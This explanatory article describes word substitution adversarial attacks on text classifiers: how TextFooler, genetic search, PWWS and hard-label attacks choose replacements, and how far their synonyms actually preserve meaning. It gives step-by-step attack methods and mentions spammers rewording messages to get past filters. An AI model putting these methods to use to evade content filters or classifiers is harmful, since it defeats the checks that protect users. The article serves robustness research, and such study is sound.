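# Word substitution attacks on text classifiers and the linguistic constraints on them

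## How does a word substitution attack work?

A word substitution attack is an automatic search for word replacements that change a language model's output but should preserve the text's meaning. The usual target is a text classifier, a model that sorts texts into fixed categories, such as positive and negative film reviews or spam and legitimate email. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a sentiment classifier rated the phrase "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but negative with 100% confidence when "spotless" replaced "perfect". Researchers call such an altered text an adversarial example.

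Word substitution attacks adapt an idea from image recognition, where changing many pixels, each too slightly for the eye to notice, can make a classifier mislabel a picture. In text, readers can see every new word, and a single one can drastically change the meaning of a whole document, as Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues noted in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018). Attackers therefore use synonyms, which the reader can see but which should leave the meaning unchanged. This works only if the new word is a synonym in that sentence and fits its grammar, and much of the research on these attacks examines how often it does.

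Researchers mostly run these attacks to test how robust a classifier is, but spammers could use them too. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a spammer who rewords a message until it passes the filter and still says what the spammer wants. Attacks from 2019 and 2020 remain standard test material. *RTD-Guard* (2026), a paper on detecting adversarial texts, uses four of them as its benchmark, on the grounds that spell-checkers catch attacks that misspell words, and attacks that rewrite whole sentences succeed less often and drift further from the original meaning.

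### The classifier and the attacker

A classifier takes a text X and gives each possible label a score between 0 and 1. The scores add up to 1, and the classifier predicts the label with the highest score. The score of label Y on text X is written p(Y | X), and researchers usually call it the model's confidence. The model under attack is called the victim model.

Most word substitution attacks assume a black-box setting, in which the attacker does not know the victim model's architecture, parameters or training data, and can only submit texts, called queries, and read the outputs. If the outputs include confidence scores, the attacker can tell that a replacement helps even when it does not change the prediction, for example when it lowers the score of the correct label from 0.94 to 0.81. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, call an attack that uses these scores a soft-label attack.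 In a hard-label attack, the attacker sees only the predicted label, which, according to Guo and colleagues, is all that most commercial interfaces return. Queries cost money, and a long run of nearly identical texts may reveal the attack.

### Word vectors and cosine similarity

An attack needs near-synonyms, and several of the best-known attacks get them from word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers, often 300, that represents a word. Training gives similar embeddings to words that occur in similar contexts. For example, "lettuce" is likely to appear around "salad" and unlikely to appear around "train" (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026, *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*).

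The common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For example, the products for (3, 4) and (4, 3) add up to 24 and each vector has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The similarity is 0 for vectors at right angles and 1 for vectors that point the same way.

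"Good" and "bad" have opposite meanings but fit into many of the same sentences, so a plain embedding may well place them close together. The attacks below therefore use counter-fitted embeddings, which are adjusted after training to pull listed synonyms together and push listed antonyms apart. A sentence encoder turns a whole passage, rather than a single word, into one vector, so cosine similarity can be used to compare the passage before and after a replacement.

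### What counts as a successful attack

The cleanest definition of an adversarial example uses an imaginary judge. Wang, Jin and colleagues suppose an oracle c that always gives the correct label, and write f for the classifier. An altered text x′ close to the original x is then adversarial if

f(x′) ≠ c(x′) = c(x) = f(x)

A word substitution attack succeeds when the classifier labels the original text correctly, the substitution does not change the correct label, and the classifier labels the new text incorrectly. The second condition is crucial because a changed prediction is not always an error. If an attack turns "a dull film" into "a quiet film" and the prediction moves from negative to positive, the classifier may be right both times.

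An automatic search has no such oracle, so attacks rely on tests that a program can run. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) bases its definition on these tests. An attack succeeds when the altered text meets a goal and satisfies every constraint in a set. For a classifier, the goal is normally any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). The constraints fall into four types, which the paper illustrates with altered versions of the first line of Shakespeare's Sonnet 18, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", that violate them.

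| Constraint | A line that breaks it | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? | The comparison is now a different one |
| Grammar | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? | The verb has the wrong form |
| Overlap | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? | Too many characters differ from the original |
| Non-suspicion | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? | Sense and grammar survive, but "gonna" beside "thee" looks like tampering |

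A substitution can satisfy one type of constraint and violate another. "Compares" is ungrammatical, but the line is still easy to understand. "Gonna" is a fair paraphrase, but its first recorded use dates from 1806, about two centuries after the line was written. Even a substitution that preserves meaning perfectly can change the correct label, as when "wherefore" replaces "why" in a task that distinguishes Modern from Early Modern English.

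Which constraints matter depends on the attacker and the target. Someone who wants to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs correct grammar. Someone who distributes pirated books does not need to avoid suspicion, since the readers know that the file has been altered and do not mind. Wording that looks natural in a small child's homework would look odd in an academic paper. Morris and colleagues apply the constraints on meaning, grammar and non-suspicion to word substitution attacks, because the people who designed these attacks said that their texts met all three. The overlap constraint is usually a cap on the share of words that the attack may change.

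Two figures summarise how an attack fares against a model. The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts for which the search finds a version that changes the prediction and passes the constraints. Attacks normally start only from texts that the model classifies correctly, since otherwise there is nothing to overturn. After-attack accuracy is the model's accuracy on the test set once every successful alteration is in place. Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, give the formula that links the two:

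attack success rate = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

Papers generally also report the share of words changed, a sentence-similarity score and the number of queries. Programs compute all of these. A text that passes the automatic constraints counts as a success in the first two figures even if a human reader would say the meaning has changed.

### Candidates, constraints and search

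In *TextAttack*, which describes a software library of the same name, Morris and colleagues divide attacks into interchangeable components. With the goal fixed as "any wrong label", three components remain: a source of candidates, which supplies the words that may replace a given word; a set of constraints; and a search, which determines which words to replace, in what order and with which candidates.

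An attack needs a search strategy because a text has too many possible altered versions to try them all. If a text has W words and each has T candidates, there are (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions, as Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Searching for a Search Method*. For a twenty-word review with 50 candidates per word, that is about 10^34. Constraints reduce the number, but still leave far too many versions to try.

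Three attacks recur throughout the literature. TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* by Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), takes its candidates from counter-fitted embeddings and filters them by word similarity, part of speech and sentence similarity. It searches greedily, making the best available change at each step and never going back. The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues uses the same kind of embeddings but filters candidates with a language model and a cap on changed words, and it evolves a population of altered texts. PWWS, which Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* and named after the last four words of that title, takes synonyms from WordNet, a large lexical database of English. It is also greedy but orders the words differently from TextFooler, and the only check on meaning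 in its TextAttack version is that candidates come from WordNet.

Attacks differ in all three components, so a higher success rate does not by itself mean a better search. Looser constraints can also raise the success rate, because they allow more texts, including more that fool the model.

### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler begins by finding the words on which the prediction depends most. It has no access to the model's internals, so it deletes each word in turn and queries the model again. Let Y be the original prediction and X∖w the text without the word w. If the model still predicts Y after the deletion, the importance of w is the drop in confidence:

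I(w) = p(Y | X) − p(Y | X∖w)

If the deletion tips the prediction over to another label Z, the score also counts what Z has gained:

I(w) = (p(Y | X) − p(Y | X∖w)) + (p(Z | X∖w) − p(Z | X))

With only two labels, any drop in Y's probability raises Z's by the same amount, so the second formula doubles the first. Words whose removal flips the prediction therefore rank much higher.

The algorithm sorts the words by importance and removes stop words, common function words such as "the", "when" and "none", because replacing them tends to break the grammar. It then attacks the remaining words in order, following four steps for each.

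1. The algorithm collects the 50 nearest neighbours of the word in the counter-fitted embeddings, leaving out any whose cosine similarity with it is too low. Jin and colleagues give 0.7 as the minimum. The programmers who rebuilt the attack for TextAttack found that the released code actually uses 0.5, so the published results probably rest on a looser filter than the paper describes.
2. A part-of-speech filter removes candidates whose word class differs from that of the original word.
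3. Each surviving candidate goes into the sentence, and a sentence encoder, Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, compares the result with the text as it stood before this replacement. Candidates that push the similarity below a set threshold drop out. Jin and colleagues' pseudocode makes this comparison with the current, possibly already altered text, and not with the original, so several small shifts in meaning can pass one by one and add up.
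4. The algorithm queries the victim model with each remaining version. If at least one changes the prediction, the attack is over, and among the versions that do so it returns the one most similar to the original text. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers the confidence in Y the most, provided that there is any drop, and goes on to the next word.

If the words run out before the prediction changes, the attack has failed on that text.

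Suppose a classifier rates the text "A moving story with a clever ending" positive with a score of 0.94. All the scores in this example are invented, and it lists only a few of the 50 neighbours.

Deleting "moving" lowers the positive score to 0.70, so its importance is 0.24. "Story" has an importance of 0.02. Deleting "ending" raises the score to 0.95, so its importance is −0.01. Deleting "clever" lowers the score to 0.42 and flips the prediction to negative. Its importance is therefore the fall in the positive score plus the rise in the negative score, (0.94 − 0.42) + (0.58 − 0.06) = 1.04. The attack skips "a", "with" and "a" because they are stop words. It tries the remaining words in the order "clever", "moving", "story", "ending".

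Suppose that the sentence-similarity threshold is 0.80. The candidates for "clever" fare as follows.

| Candidate | Cosine with "clever" | Part of speech | Sentence similarity | Positive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smart | 0.86 | adjective | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| ingenious | 0.82 | adjective | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| cleverly | 0.80 | adverb: out | | |
| cunning | 0.76 | adjective | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| wily | 0.72 | adjective | 0.74: out | |

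None of the three remaining candidates brings the positive score below 0.5. "Cunning" comes closest, so the attack uses it, and the text becomes "A moving story with a cunning ending".

The attack next tries to replace "moving". The candidates "touching", "poignant" and "shifting" pass the filters. The positive score is 0.52 with "touching", which is too high to change the label, but 0.47 with "poignant" and 0.31 with "shifting", which are both low enough. The algorithm now chooses between these two by similarity to the original instead of by the drop in score. "Poignant" has a similarity of 0.90 and "shifting" 0.83, so the attack returns "A poignant story with a cunning ending", which the classifier rates negative. The attack has changed two of the seven words and used 14 queries: one for the original, seven for the deletions and six for the candidates.

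Most readers would accept "poignant" as a replacement for "moving". "Cunning" is more doubtful because it suggests deceit, which "clever" does not. If the sentence encoder had scored "shifting" above "poignant", the attack would have chosen "shifting", which matches the wrong sense of "moving", and the result would still have counted as a success.

### Results from 2019, and what the word ranking contributes

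Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on 1,000 test examples per dataset. The strongest model they attacked was a 110-million-parameter version of BERT, a pre-trained language model from 2018. They fine-tuned it separately for each task.

| Dataset | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (short film reviews) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
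| IMDB (long film reviews) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG's News (news topics) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake News (real or fake) | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

On the short film reviews, the success rate is (86.0 − 11.5) / 86.0, or 86.6%, with about three words changed per review. Older architectures were even less robust. A convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB fell from 89.2% to 0.0% after changes to 3.5% of the words. Fake News was the hardest dataset for the attack. It was easy to make the classifier label a real article as fake, but much harder to make it label a fake article as real.

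These numbers made TextFooler the standard baseline. However, BERT is a small, old model by 2026 standards, and the figures depend on the constraints that Jin and colleagues chose, so they are not a reliable estimate of how today's language models would do.

Jin and colleagues concluded that ranking the words is crucial to the attack. They tested this by choosing the words at random while keeping the share of changed words and everything else the same. BERT's accuracy on the short reviews was 68.3% after the random attack, compared with 11.5% after the ranked one. On AG's News it was 80.8% compared with 12.5%, and on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, 59.2% compared with 4.0%.

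Yoo and colleagues later found a much smaller effect. They also compared the deletion ranking with a random order, but let both attacks continue until the prediction changed or every word had been tried. Against BERT on the short reviews, with embedding neighbours as candidates and constraints they chose themselves, the ranked attack succeeded on 17.0% of texts and the random one on 17.6%. On Yelp the figures were 33.7% and 29.9%. The ranked attack did much better only with a source that supplied many more candidates, succeeding on 91.9% of Yelp texts against 72.3% for the random one. The two findings are compatible, because the order matters more when an attack may change only one word in six than when it can go through the whole text and eventually reach the important words. The ranking therefore seems mainly to reduce the number of changed words. It does not save queries on short texts,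 because the deletions themselves require queries. On the short reviews, the ranked attack used 29 queries per success, against 12 for the random one.

### Genetic and saliency-weighted searches

A greedy search cannot undo its early choices. In the worked example, "cunning" went in first and stayed, even though "poignant" might have been enough alone. The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues avoids this by keeping 60 altered versions of the text at once, each starting with one replacement. The algorithm picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours, and takes up to eight neighbours from the counter-fitted embeddings. It keeps the four that a language model rates most likely in that context and inserts the one that most raises the score of the wrong label. That score is also the version's "fitness". The next generation consists of the fittest version and new versions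 called children. To make each child, the algorithm draws two parents at random, with better odds for fitter ones, takes each word from one parent or the other at random, and then makes one further replacement. A bad early choice can disappear when a child inherits the original word from its other parent. The search stops when a version fools the model, or after 20 generations.

This attack, allowed to change at most 20% of the words, succeeded on 97% of reviews against a recurrent network trained on IMDB and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy version that repeated the replacement step without a population succeeded on 52% and changed 19%. In one published example, the attack changed "terrible acting, terrible plot" to "horrific acting, horrific plot" and "kids" to "youngsters", and the model's rating went from negative with 78.0% confidence to positive with 59.8%. The attack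 is slow, taking 43.5 seconds per success on one graphics card. Short texts also allow fewer possible substitutions. On SNLI, where the attacked sentence averages nine words, the success rate was 70%.

PWWS stays with the greedy approach but changes the ranking. TextFooler asks how much the model relies on a word before it has looked at a single replacement, and a word can matter a great deal and still have no synonym that does any damage. Ren and colleagues therefore combine two quantities. The saliency S(w) is the drop in confidence when a placeholder for an unknown word takes the place of w. The second quantity, ΔP(w), is the drop that the most damaging synonym of w achieves. The score that fixes the order is

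H(w) = softmax(S)(w) × ΔP(w)

where the softmax function turns the saliencies of all the words into positive weights that add up to 1. The algorithm then makes the replacements from the highest score down until the prediction changes. It has to try every synonym of every word before it makes the first replacement, so it tends to need more queries than TextFooler's ranking. PWWS also replaces names, and here "synonym" stops being the right word: a place name gives way to another place name, one that is frequent in texts with other labels.

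A low after-attack accuracy shows how a model handles the worst replacements a search can find, and the same model may cope quite well with ordinary variation in wording. Ren and colleagues compared their attack, PWWS, with random synonym replacement on IMDB. PWWS reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 86.55% to 5.50% by changing 3.81% of the words. Random replacement from the same WordNet lists, repeated until the prediction changed, left the accuracy at 45.36% and changed 22.01% of the words. Wang and Wang used a different random procedure, which reduced a recurrent network's accuracy only from 88.8% to 80.6%, while PWWS reduced it to 26.3%.

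Genetic search is still in use, and a recent example shows why an attack's success rate should be reported with its constraints. Singh and colleagues report that their attack, GAversary, reduced a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8% in the best case, while BAE, an older attack that uses BERT to propose replacements, reduced it to 27.6%. However, GAversary changes nearly twice as many words and places no constraint on part of speech or semantic similarity. Under the two-part definition of Morris and colleagues, the 5.8% shows that the attack met its goal, but not how many of the altered texts are fair adversarial examples.

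All of these searches need confidence scores. An attacker who gets only labels cannot tell a promising replacement from a useless one until the prediction flips. Hard-label attacks therefore replace words at random until the label changes, which usually leaves the text badly mangled, and then repair the text while keeping the wrong label. In the version of Guo and colleagues, the algorithm repeatedly tries a random synonym at one of the changed positions. Before querying the classifier, it accepts or rejects the new text at random, with a probability that depends on how often that position has featured in earlier successes and on the text's similarity to the original, grammar errors and fluency. Guo and colleagues tested the method on six models, including BERT, LLaMA 2 and GPT-4o, and it did better than the earlier hard-label attacks on all four of their datasets. Apart from a part-of-speech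 filter at the start, the method treats similarity and grammar as quantities to improve until its queries run out, rather than as tests the text must pass.

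## Where do the candidate synonyms come from?

Attacks on general English text take their candidate sets, the unfiltered lists of possible replacements, from four kinds of source: a dictionary of synonyms, word embeddings, a language model that predicts words from their context, or a dictionary that breaks meanings into smaller units. None of the four supplies only synonyms. A short, careful list leaves the search few options, so most attacks use long lists with many wrong words and rely on the constraints to remove them.

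### WordNet

WordNet groups English words into sets of synonyms by sense, so a word with five senses belongs to five sets. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives the example of a film review that contains the sentence "I highly recommend it". In WordNet, one sense of "recommend" is to express a good opinion of something, and the only other word in that set is "commend". Another sense is to push for something, and that set includes "urge" and "advocate". Only "commend" fits the review. It is a matched-sense synonym, which means a synonym for the sense that the original word has in its sentence.

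PWWS, the saliency-weighted attack of Ren and colleagues, pools the synonyms of all of a word's senses. Both "urge" and "commend" are therefore equally eligible to replace "recommend", and the attack may change "I highly recommend it" in a review to "I highly urge it".

WordNet also lacks synonyms for many words, particularly proper nouns, and offers only a few for most others. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) found between 3.1 and 3.6 WordNet substitutes per word on average in three datasets, counting all of a word's senses together.

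### Counter-fitted embeddings

An attack that uses embeddings can always find candidates, because every word has nearest neighbours. But these neighbours include opposites, because words such as "good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) found such pairs close together in GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, and devised a method called counter-fitting to separate them.

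| Word | Nearest neighbours in GloVe | Nearest neighbours after counter-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

Counter-fitting starts from pre-trained word embeddings and adjusts the vectors to minimise a loss function with three terms. It measures the distance between two vectors as d(u, w) = 1 − cos(u, w), so vectors that point the same way are 0 apart and vectors at right angles are 1 apart. Below, u and w are the original vectors of two words, and u′ and w′ are the adjusted ones.

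The first, antonym repel, runs over all listed pairs of antonyms:

AR = Σ max(0, δ − d(u′, w′))

Mrkšić and colleagues set δ to 1, so a pair of antonyms stops adding to the loss once the angle between their vectors is at least 90 degrees.

The second, synonym attract, runs over all listed pairs of synonyms:

SA = Σ max(0, d(u′, w′) − γ)

Here γ is 0, so a pair of synonyms adds to the cost until its vectors point in exactly the same direction.

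The third, vector space preservation, runs over all pairs of words that were close neighbours at the start, meaning at most 0.2 apart:

VSP = Σ max(0, d(u′, w′) − d(u, w))

The VSP term penalises moving words away from their original neighbours, which preserves what the embeddings learned from ordinary text. The total loss is a weighted sum, k₁AR + k₂SA + k₃VSP, and Mrkšić and colleagues gave the three terms equal weight.

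Suppose, with invented numbers, that "expensive" and "cheap" start with a cosine of 0.7. Their distance is then 0.3, and the pair adds 0.7 to the first term. "Expensive" and "costly" have a cosine of 0.6 and add 0.4 to the second. Moving "expensive" away from "cheap" and towards "costly" reduces both terms. But if "pricey" stays where it is and its distance from "expensive" grows from 0.10 to 0.25, the third term rises by 0.15. The total is lowest when "pricey" moves with "expensive", even if "pricey" isn't in any of the lists.

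This side effect is useful because the lists are short. Mrkšić and colleagues had 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. The synonyms came from the Paraphrase Database (PPDB), a large collection of English paraphrases, and the antonyms came from PPDB and WordNet.

The adjustment partly worked. On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people have ranked by similarity, the rank correlation between GloVe and the human ranking rose from 0.41 to 0.58. For a better set of starting vectors, it rose from 0.69 to 0.74, while individual annotators averaged 0.78. In that better set, "north" and "south" no longer counted as near-synonyms after the adjustment, but "bride" and "groom" still did, as did "dinner" and "breakfast". Unlike "north" and "south", these pairs are not listed as antonyms, and people use the words in each pair in much the same contexts.

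Two problems remain for an attacker. First, a word's neighbours may be the wrong part of speech. "Afford" cannot replace "expensive", for example, because it is a verb, and a part-of-speech filter is meant to catch such cases. Second, each spelling has a single vector for all its senses, so some neighbours may fit the wrong sense. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, give the example "The restaurant service was poor", where a search for neighbours of "poor" may turn up "broke".

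### Masked language models

A masked language model, such as BERT, learns to predict hidden words from the words on both sides, so it can propose words that fit a particular sentence. Neither WordNet nor an embedding can do this. Attacks use masked language models in two ways.

BAE, the attack of Garg and Ramakrishnan, hides the word it wants to replace and takes a masked language model's 50 most likely fillers. The fillers tend to be fluent. Where TextFooler turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", BAE produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". However, the model does not see the original word. Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that in "the food was good", "bad" fits the gap as well as "good". BAE relies on a part-of-speech filter and a sentence encoder to reject such candidates.

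Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, feed the model the whole sentence with nothing hidden, and read off the most likely words at the position they want to change. They argue that if "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", the model has no reason to prefer "cat" to "dog", whereas a visible "cat" steers it towards related words. This is also cheaper, since one pass through the model yields candidates for every position. BERT splits rare words into pieces, and for these the attack combines candidate pieces and keeps the combinations that the model finds most fluent. (Chiang and Lee's paper describes the two attacks the other way round, with BERT-Attack hiding the word and BAE showing it.)

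Showing BERT the original word helps, but the candidates it produces are not always synonyms. BERT does not separate synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks Li and colleagues remove antonyms with a dictionary. They concede that some of the remaining candidates are antonyms or irrelevant words. In one of their published successes, a reviewer's "i highly recommend it" becomes "i inordinately recommend it", which suggests that the recommendation is excessive.

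The attack was nevertheless stronger than TextFooler on several datasets. On Yelp it reduced BERT's accuracy to 5.1% by changing 4.1% of the words, while TextFooler reached 6.6% by changing 12.8%. The two attacks also filter their candidates differently, so the gap is not due to the candidate source alone.

Vladika, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025), in *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution*, describe a trade-off between hiding the target word from the model and showing it. In their experience, hiding the word produces substitutes that suit the context but may be far from the original in meaning, and showing it produces little beyond synonyms and other forms of the same word. Their own method gives the model the original sentence followed by a copy with the word hidden, so the model has to fill a gap but the original word is still in the input. This method still produced antonyms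 and ungrammatical forms often enough that they added a filter based on WordNet.

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks*, had already used the same idea in an attack, because a model given only "I love this movie" with "love" hidden may well predict "hate". They also required each candidate to lie close to the original word in the counter-fitted embeddings. The results are more readable than TextFooler's, but the substitutions are not always synonymous. For "This film is a portrait of grace in this world", their attack produced "a sketch of beauty", while TextFooler produced "a spitting of grace in this universe".

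The surrounding words can also exclude good candidates for trivial reasons. *Unsupervised Lexical Substitution with Decontextualised Embeddings* (2022) points out that in the phrase "an increase in", the article "an" biases the model towards words that begin with a vowel sound, so it misses "hike" and "boost".

### Sememe dictionaries

Zang and colleagues wanted longer lists than WordNet's, without the antonyms and loosely related words that embeddings and language models bring in, so they used sememes, which linguists define as the smallest units of meaning. HowNet, the best-known sememe dictionary, describes each sense of more than 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 sememes. In the attack, one word may replace another if they have the same part of speech and a sense of one has exactly the same sememes as a sense of the other. The rule does not check which sense the word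 has in the sentence, so HowNet candidates, like PWWS's, can match the wrong sense.

The lists are much longer. Zang and colleagues also used each source in the same greedy search to attack BERT on SST-2, a dataset of short film-review sentences.

| Source | Substitutes per word, IMDB | Substitutes per word, SST-2 | Substitutes per word, SNLI | Attack success rate on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
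| Embedding neighbours, filtered by a language model | 3.44 | 3.27 | 3.42 | 56.2% |
| WordNet | 3.55 | 3.08 | 3.14 | 64.6% |
| HowNet | 13.92 | 10.97 | 12.87 | 74.8% |

The numbers in the first row are probably low because the genetic attack is set to keep at most four neighbours per word, not because neighbours are scarce.

WordNet has no synonym for "pie" in the SST-2 sentence "She breaks the pie dish". The embedding neighbours include "tart", "pizza" and "apple", but also "shoemaker". HowNet supplies 63 words, among them "cheese", "ham", "popcorn" and "chocolate". Zang and colleagues regard many of these as appropriate, which is defensible for sentiment analysis because swapping one food for another doesn't change the sentiment here. But HowNet seems to describe "pie" as little more than "food", so the attack can replace it with foods that aren't synonyms. In a task such as SNLI, where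 the classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from another, such a swap can easily change the right answer.

Longer candidate lists raise an attack's success rate even if the extra words are poor substitutes. When Zang and colleagues relaxed the limits on embedding neighbours, the genetic attack's success rate against BERT on SST-2 rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but the share of successful texts to which human raters gave the original label fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. Their HowNet attack, which used a different search method, reached 91.2%, and raters gave the original label to 72.0% of its texts. By that measure, HowNet is a better source of candidates than loosely limited embedding neighbours, at least for sentiment.

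### How many candidates are synonyms?

Chiang and Lee checked the candidates using a public collection of adversarial texts that other researchers had made by attacking classifiers of news topics, film reviews and other material. They concentrated on attacks against a BERT model trained on AG's News.

They began with PWWS, which had succeeded on 57.25% of the texts and made 26,600 replacements in 4,140 altered texts. A program determined the sense of each original word in its sentence, then looked up the synonyms of that sense and of the word's other senses. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms of the sense the word had in its sentence (matched), while 75.4% were synonyms of a different sense (mismatched). About 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as a noun for a verb or a different tense. An appendix divides the same replacements slightly differently, with 16.2% matched,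 73.2% mismatched and 6.7% in none of these groups, but in both counts about three quarters are synonyms of the wrong sense.

To avoid picking convenient examples, Chiang and Lee printed the first and the last successful text in the collection. In the first, which is about a company studying peptides, "wins grant to study" became "profits yield to bailiwick". Each new word is a synonym of the old one in some sense. For example, to win can mean to profit, and a field of study can be called a bailiwick. The article in "a company" became "amp", presumably because "A" is the symbol for the ampere. In the last text, "lineage" replaced "blood" in a sentence about a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood.

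Next, they took the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG's News texts, collected 30 candidates for each from three sources, and sorted the candidates with WordNet. The table gives the average number of candidates in each group.

| Source of the 30 candidates | Matched-sense synonyms | Synonyms of another sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
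| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

The counter-fitted embeddings give an average of 0.22 matched-sense synonyms per list, so an attacker finds one for every four or five words looked up. With BERT, an attacker has to look up about twelve words to find one if the word is hidden from the model. Showing BERT the word nearly doubles the yield, as Li and colleagues would expect, but the embeddings still yield more.

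TextFooler's constraints apparently did not pick out the few good candidates. Among the roughly 49,500 replacements in its successful attacks on the same model, 0.8% were matched-sense synonyms and 90.9% fell under "everything else", compared with 0.7% and 90.7% in the unfiltered lists. Using fewer neighbours would remove some of the worst words, but Chiang and Lee note that it often lowers the success rate, which is why attackers seldom do it.

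### Is WordNet a fair standard?

The audit counts a word as a synonym only if WordNet lists it as one, so "pie" has no synonyms, not even "tart". Scoring out of 30 is also misleading under this rule. WordNet lists only one matched-sense synonym for "recommend", so even a perfect source would score 1 out of 30, and the other 29 words would fall into the remaining columns. A more sensible maximum is Zang and colleagues' count of a little over three WordNet synonyms per word, across all senses. Counter-fitted embeddings recover 1.23 on average, very roughly a third of that, although the two counts come from different datasets.

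WordNet is also not an equally fair standard for all the sources. Mrkšić and colleagues used PPDB's synonyms for counter-fitting and deliberately left out WordNet's, so the audit tests their vectors against a list that wasn't used to make them. But counter-fitting did push apart the pairs that WordNet lists as antonyms, and the audit looked for those same pairs, so the zero in the antonym column was to be expected.

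These objections do not apply to the result for PWWS, which takes all its candidates from WordNet. The weakness of that result is that a program chooses the sense of each word. If it picks the wrong sense, a good synonym counts as mismatched, or a bad one as matched. WordNet's senses can also be close together, and a reader might accept "advocate" for "recommend" in some sentences. The exact figure of 20.2% is therefore not very reliable. But "bailiwick" and "lineage" are wrong under any reading, and if the first and last texts are at all typical, most substitutions have mismatched senses.

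The figures for embeddings and BERT are more open to dispute because they depend on what is in the last column. Chiang and Lee acknowledge that they did not ask people to judge the words in that column. They defend WordNet as a minimum requirement, arguing that a listed synonym may not fit a sentence, but a word that isn't a synonym is even less likely to fit.

Research on lexical substitution, the task of finding words that can replace a given word in a sentence, suggests that this minimum is too strict. *A Comparative Study of Lexical Substitution Approaches based on Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that for nouns, most substitutes are either WordNet synonyms or words that share a broader term with the original, as "cat" and "dog" share "animal". Lists that people write from memory have gaps as well. Lee, Donahue and colleagues (2021), in *Swords*, showed people candidates from a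 thesaurus and asked whether each one suited the sentence, instead of asking them to think of words. They obtained 4.1 times as many substitutes per word as the largest earlier benchmark, at the same quality. Applying the same procedure to Chiang and Lee's lists of 30 would show how many of the unlisted words are usable.

Vladika and colleagues provide more direct evidence. For 51% of the words in one standard benchmark, none of their model's first three suggestions appeared in the human list. The share was 54% on the stricter version of *Swords*. Many of the missing suggestions were still good. For "chips" made in a factory, the human list had "computer chip" and "fragment", and the model proposed "processors". Some words on the human lists were synonyms that did not fit the sentence, such as "consummate" for "whole" in "Tasha is not the whole of what happened". When 21 people chose between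 substitutes in 60 sentences, they picked the model's in 43.8% of cases and the human ones in 33.0%.

The survey is limited because all 21 respondents were close colleagues of the researchers. They also chose the substitute they found most suitable, which is a weaker test than asking whether the meaning stayed the same. For example, Vladika and colleagues count "complained" as a good substitute for "fumed", but it describes a much milder reaction. An attack on a sentiment classifier could exploit that difference.

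Readers can do a rough check by eye using the candidate lists that Chiang and Lee print. One headline reads "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date". For "team", the 30 counter-fitted neighbours include "squad" and "group", which a lenient reader would accept, but also "appliance", "computers", "chore" and "tooling". For "private", they include "soldier", "camera" and "undercover", and hardly any are usable. With the word hidden, BERT's candidates for "private" include "google", "facebook", "baltimore" and "ukrainian", which all fit the headline but change its meaning. With "sets" visible, its candidates include "announces", which suits the headline well but is not a synonym of "set" in WordNet. The audit therefore undercounts acceptable candidates, perhaps several-fold, but the great majority of the words in these lists are still wrong.

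### Sources in current attacks

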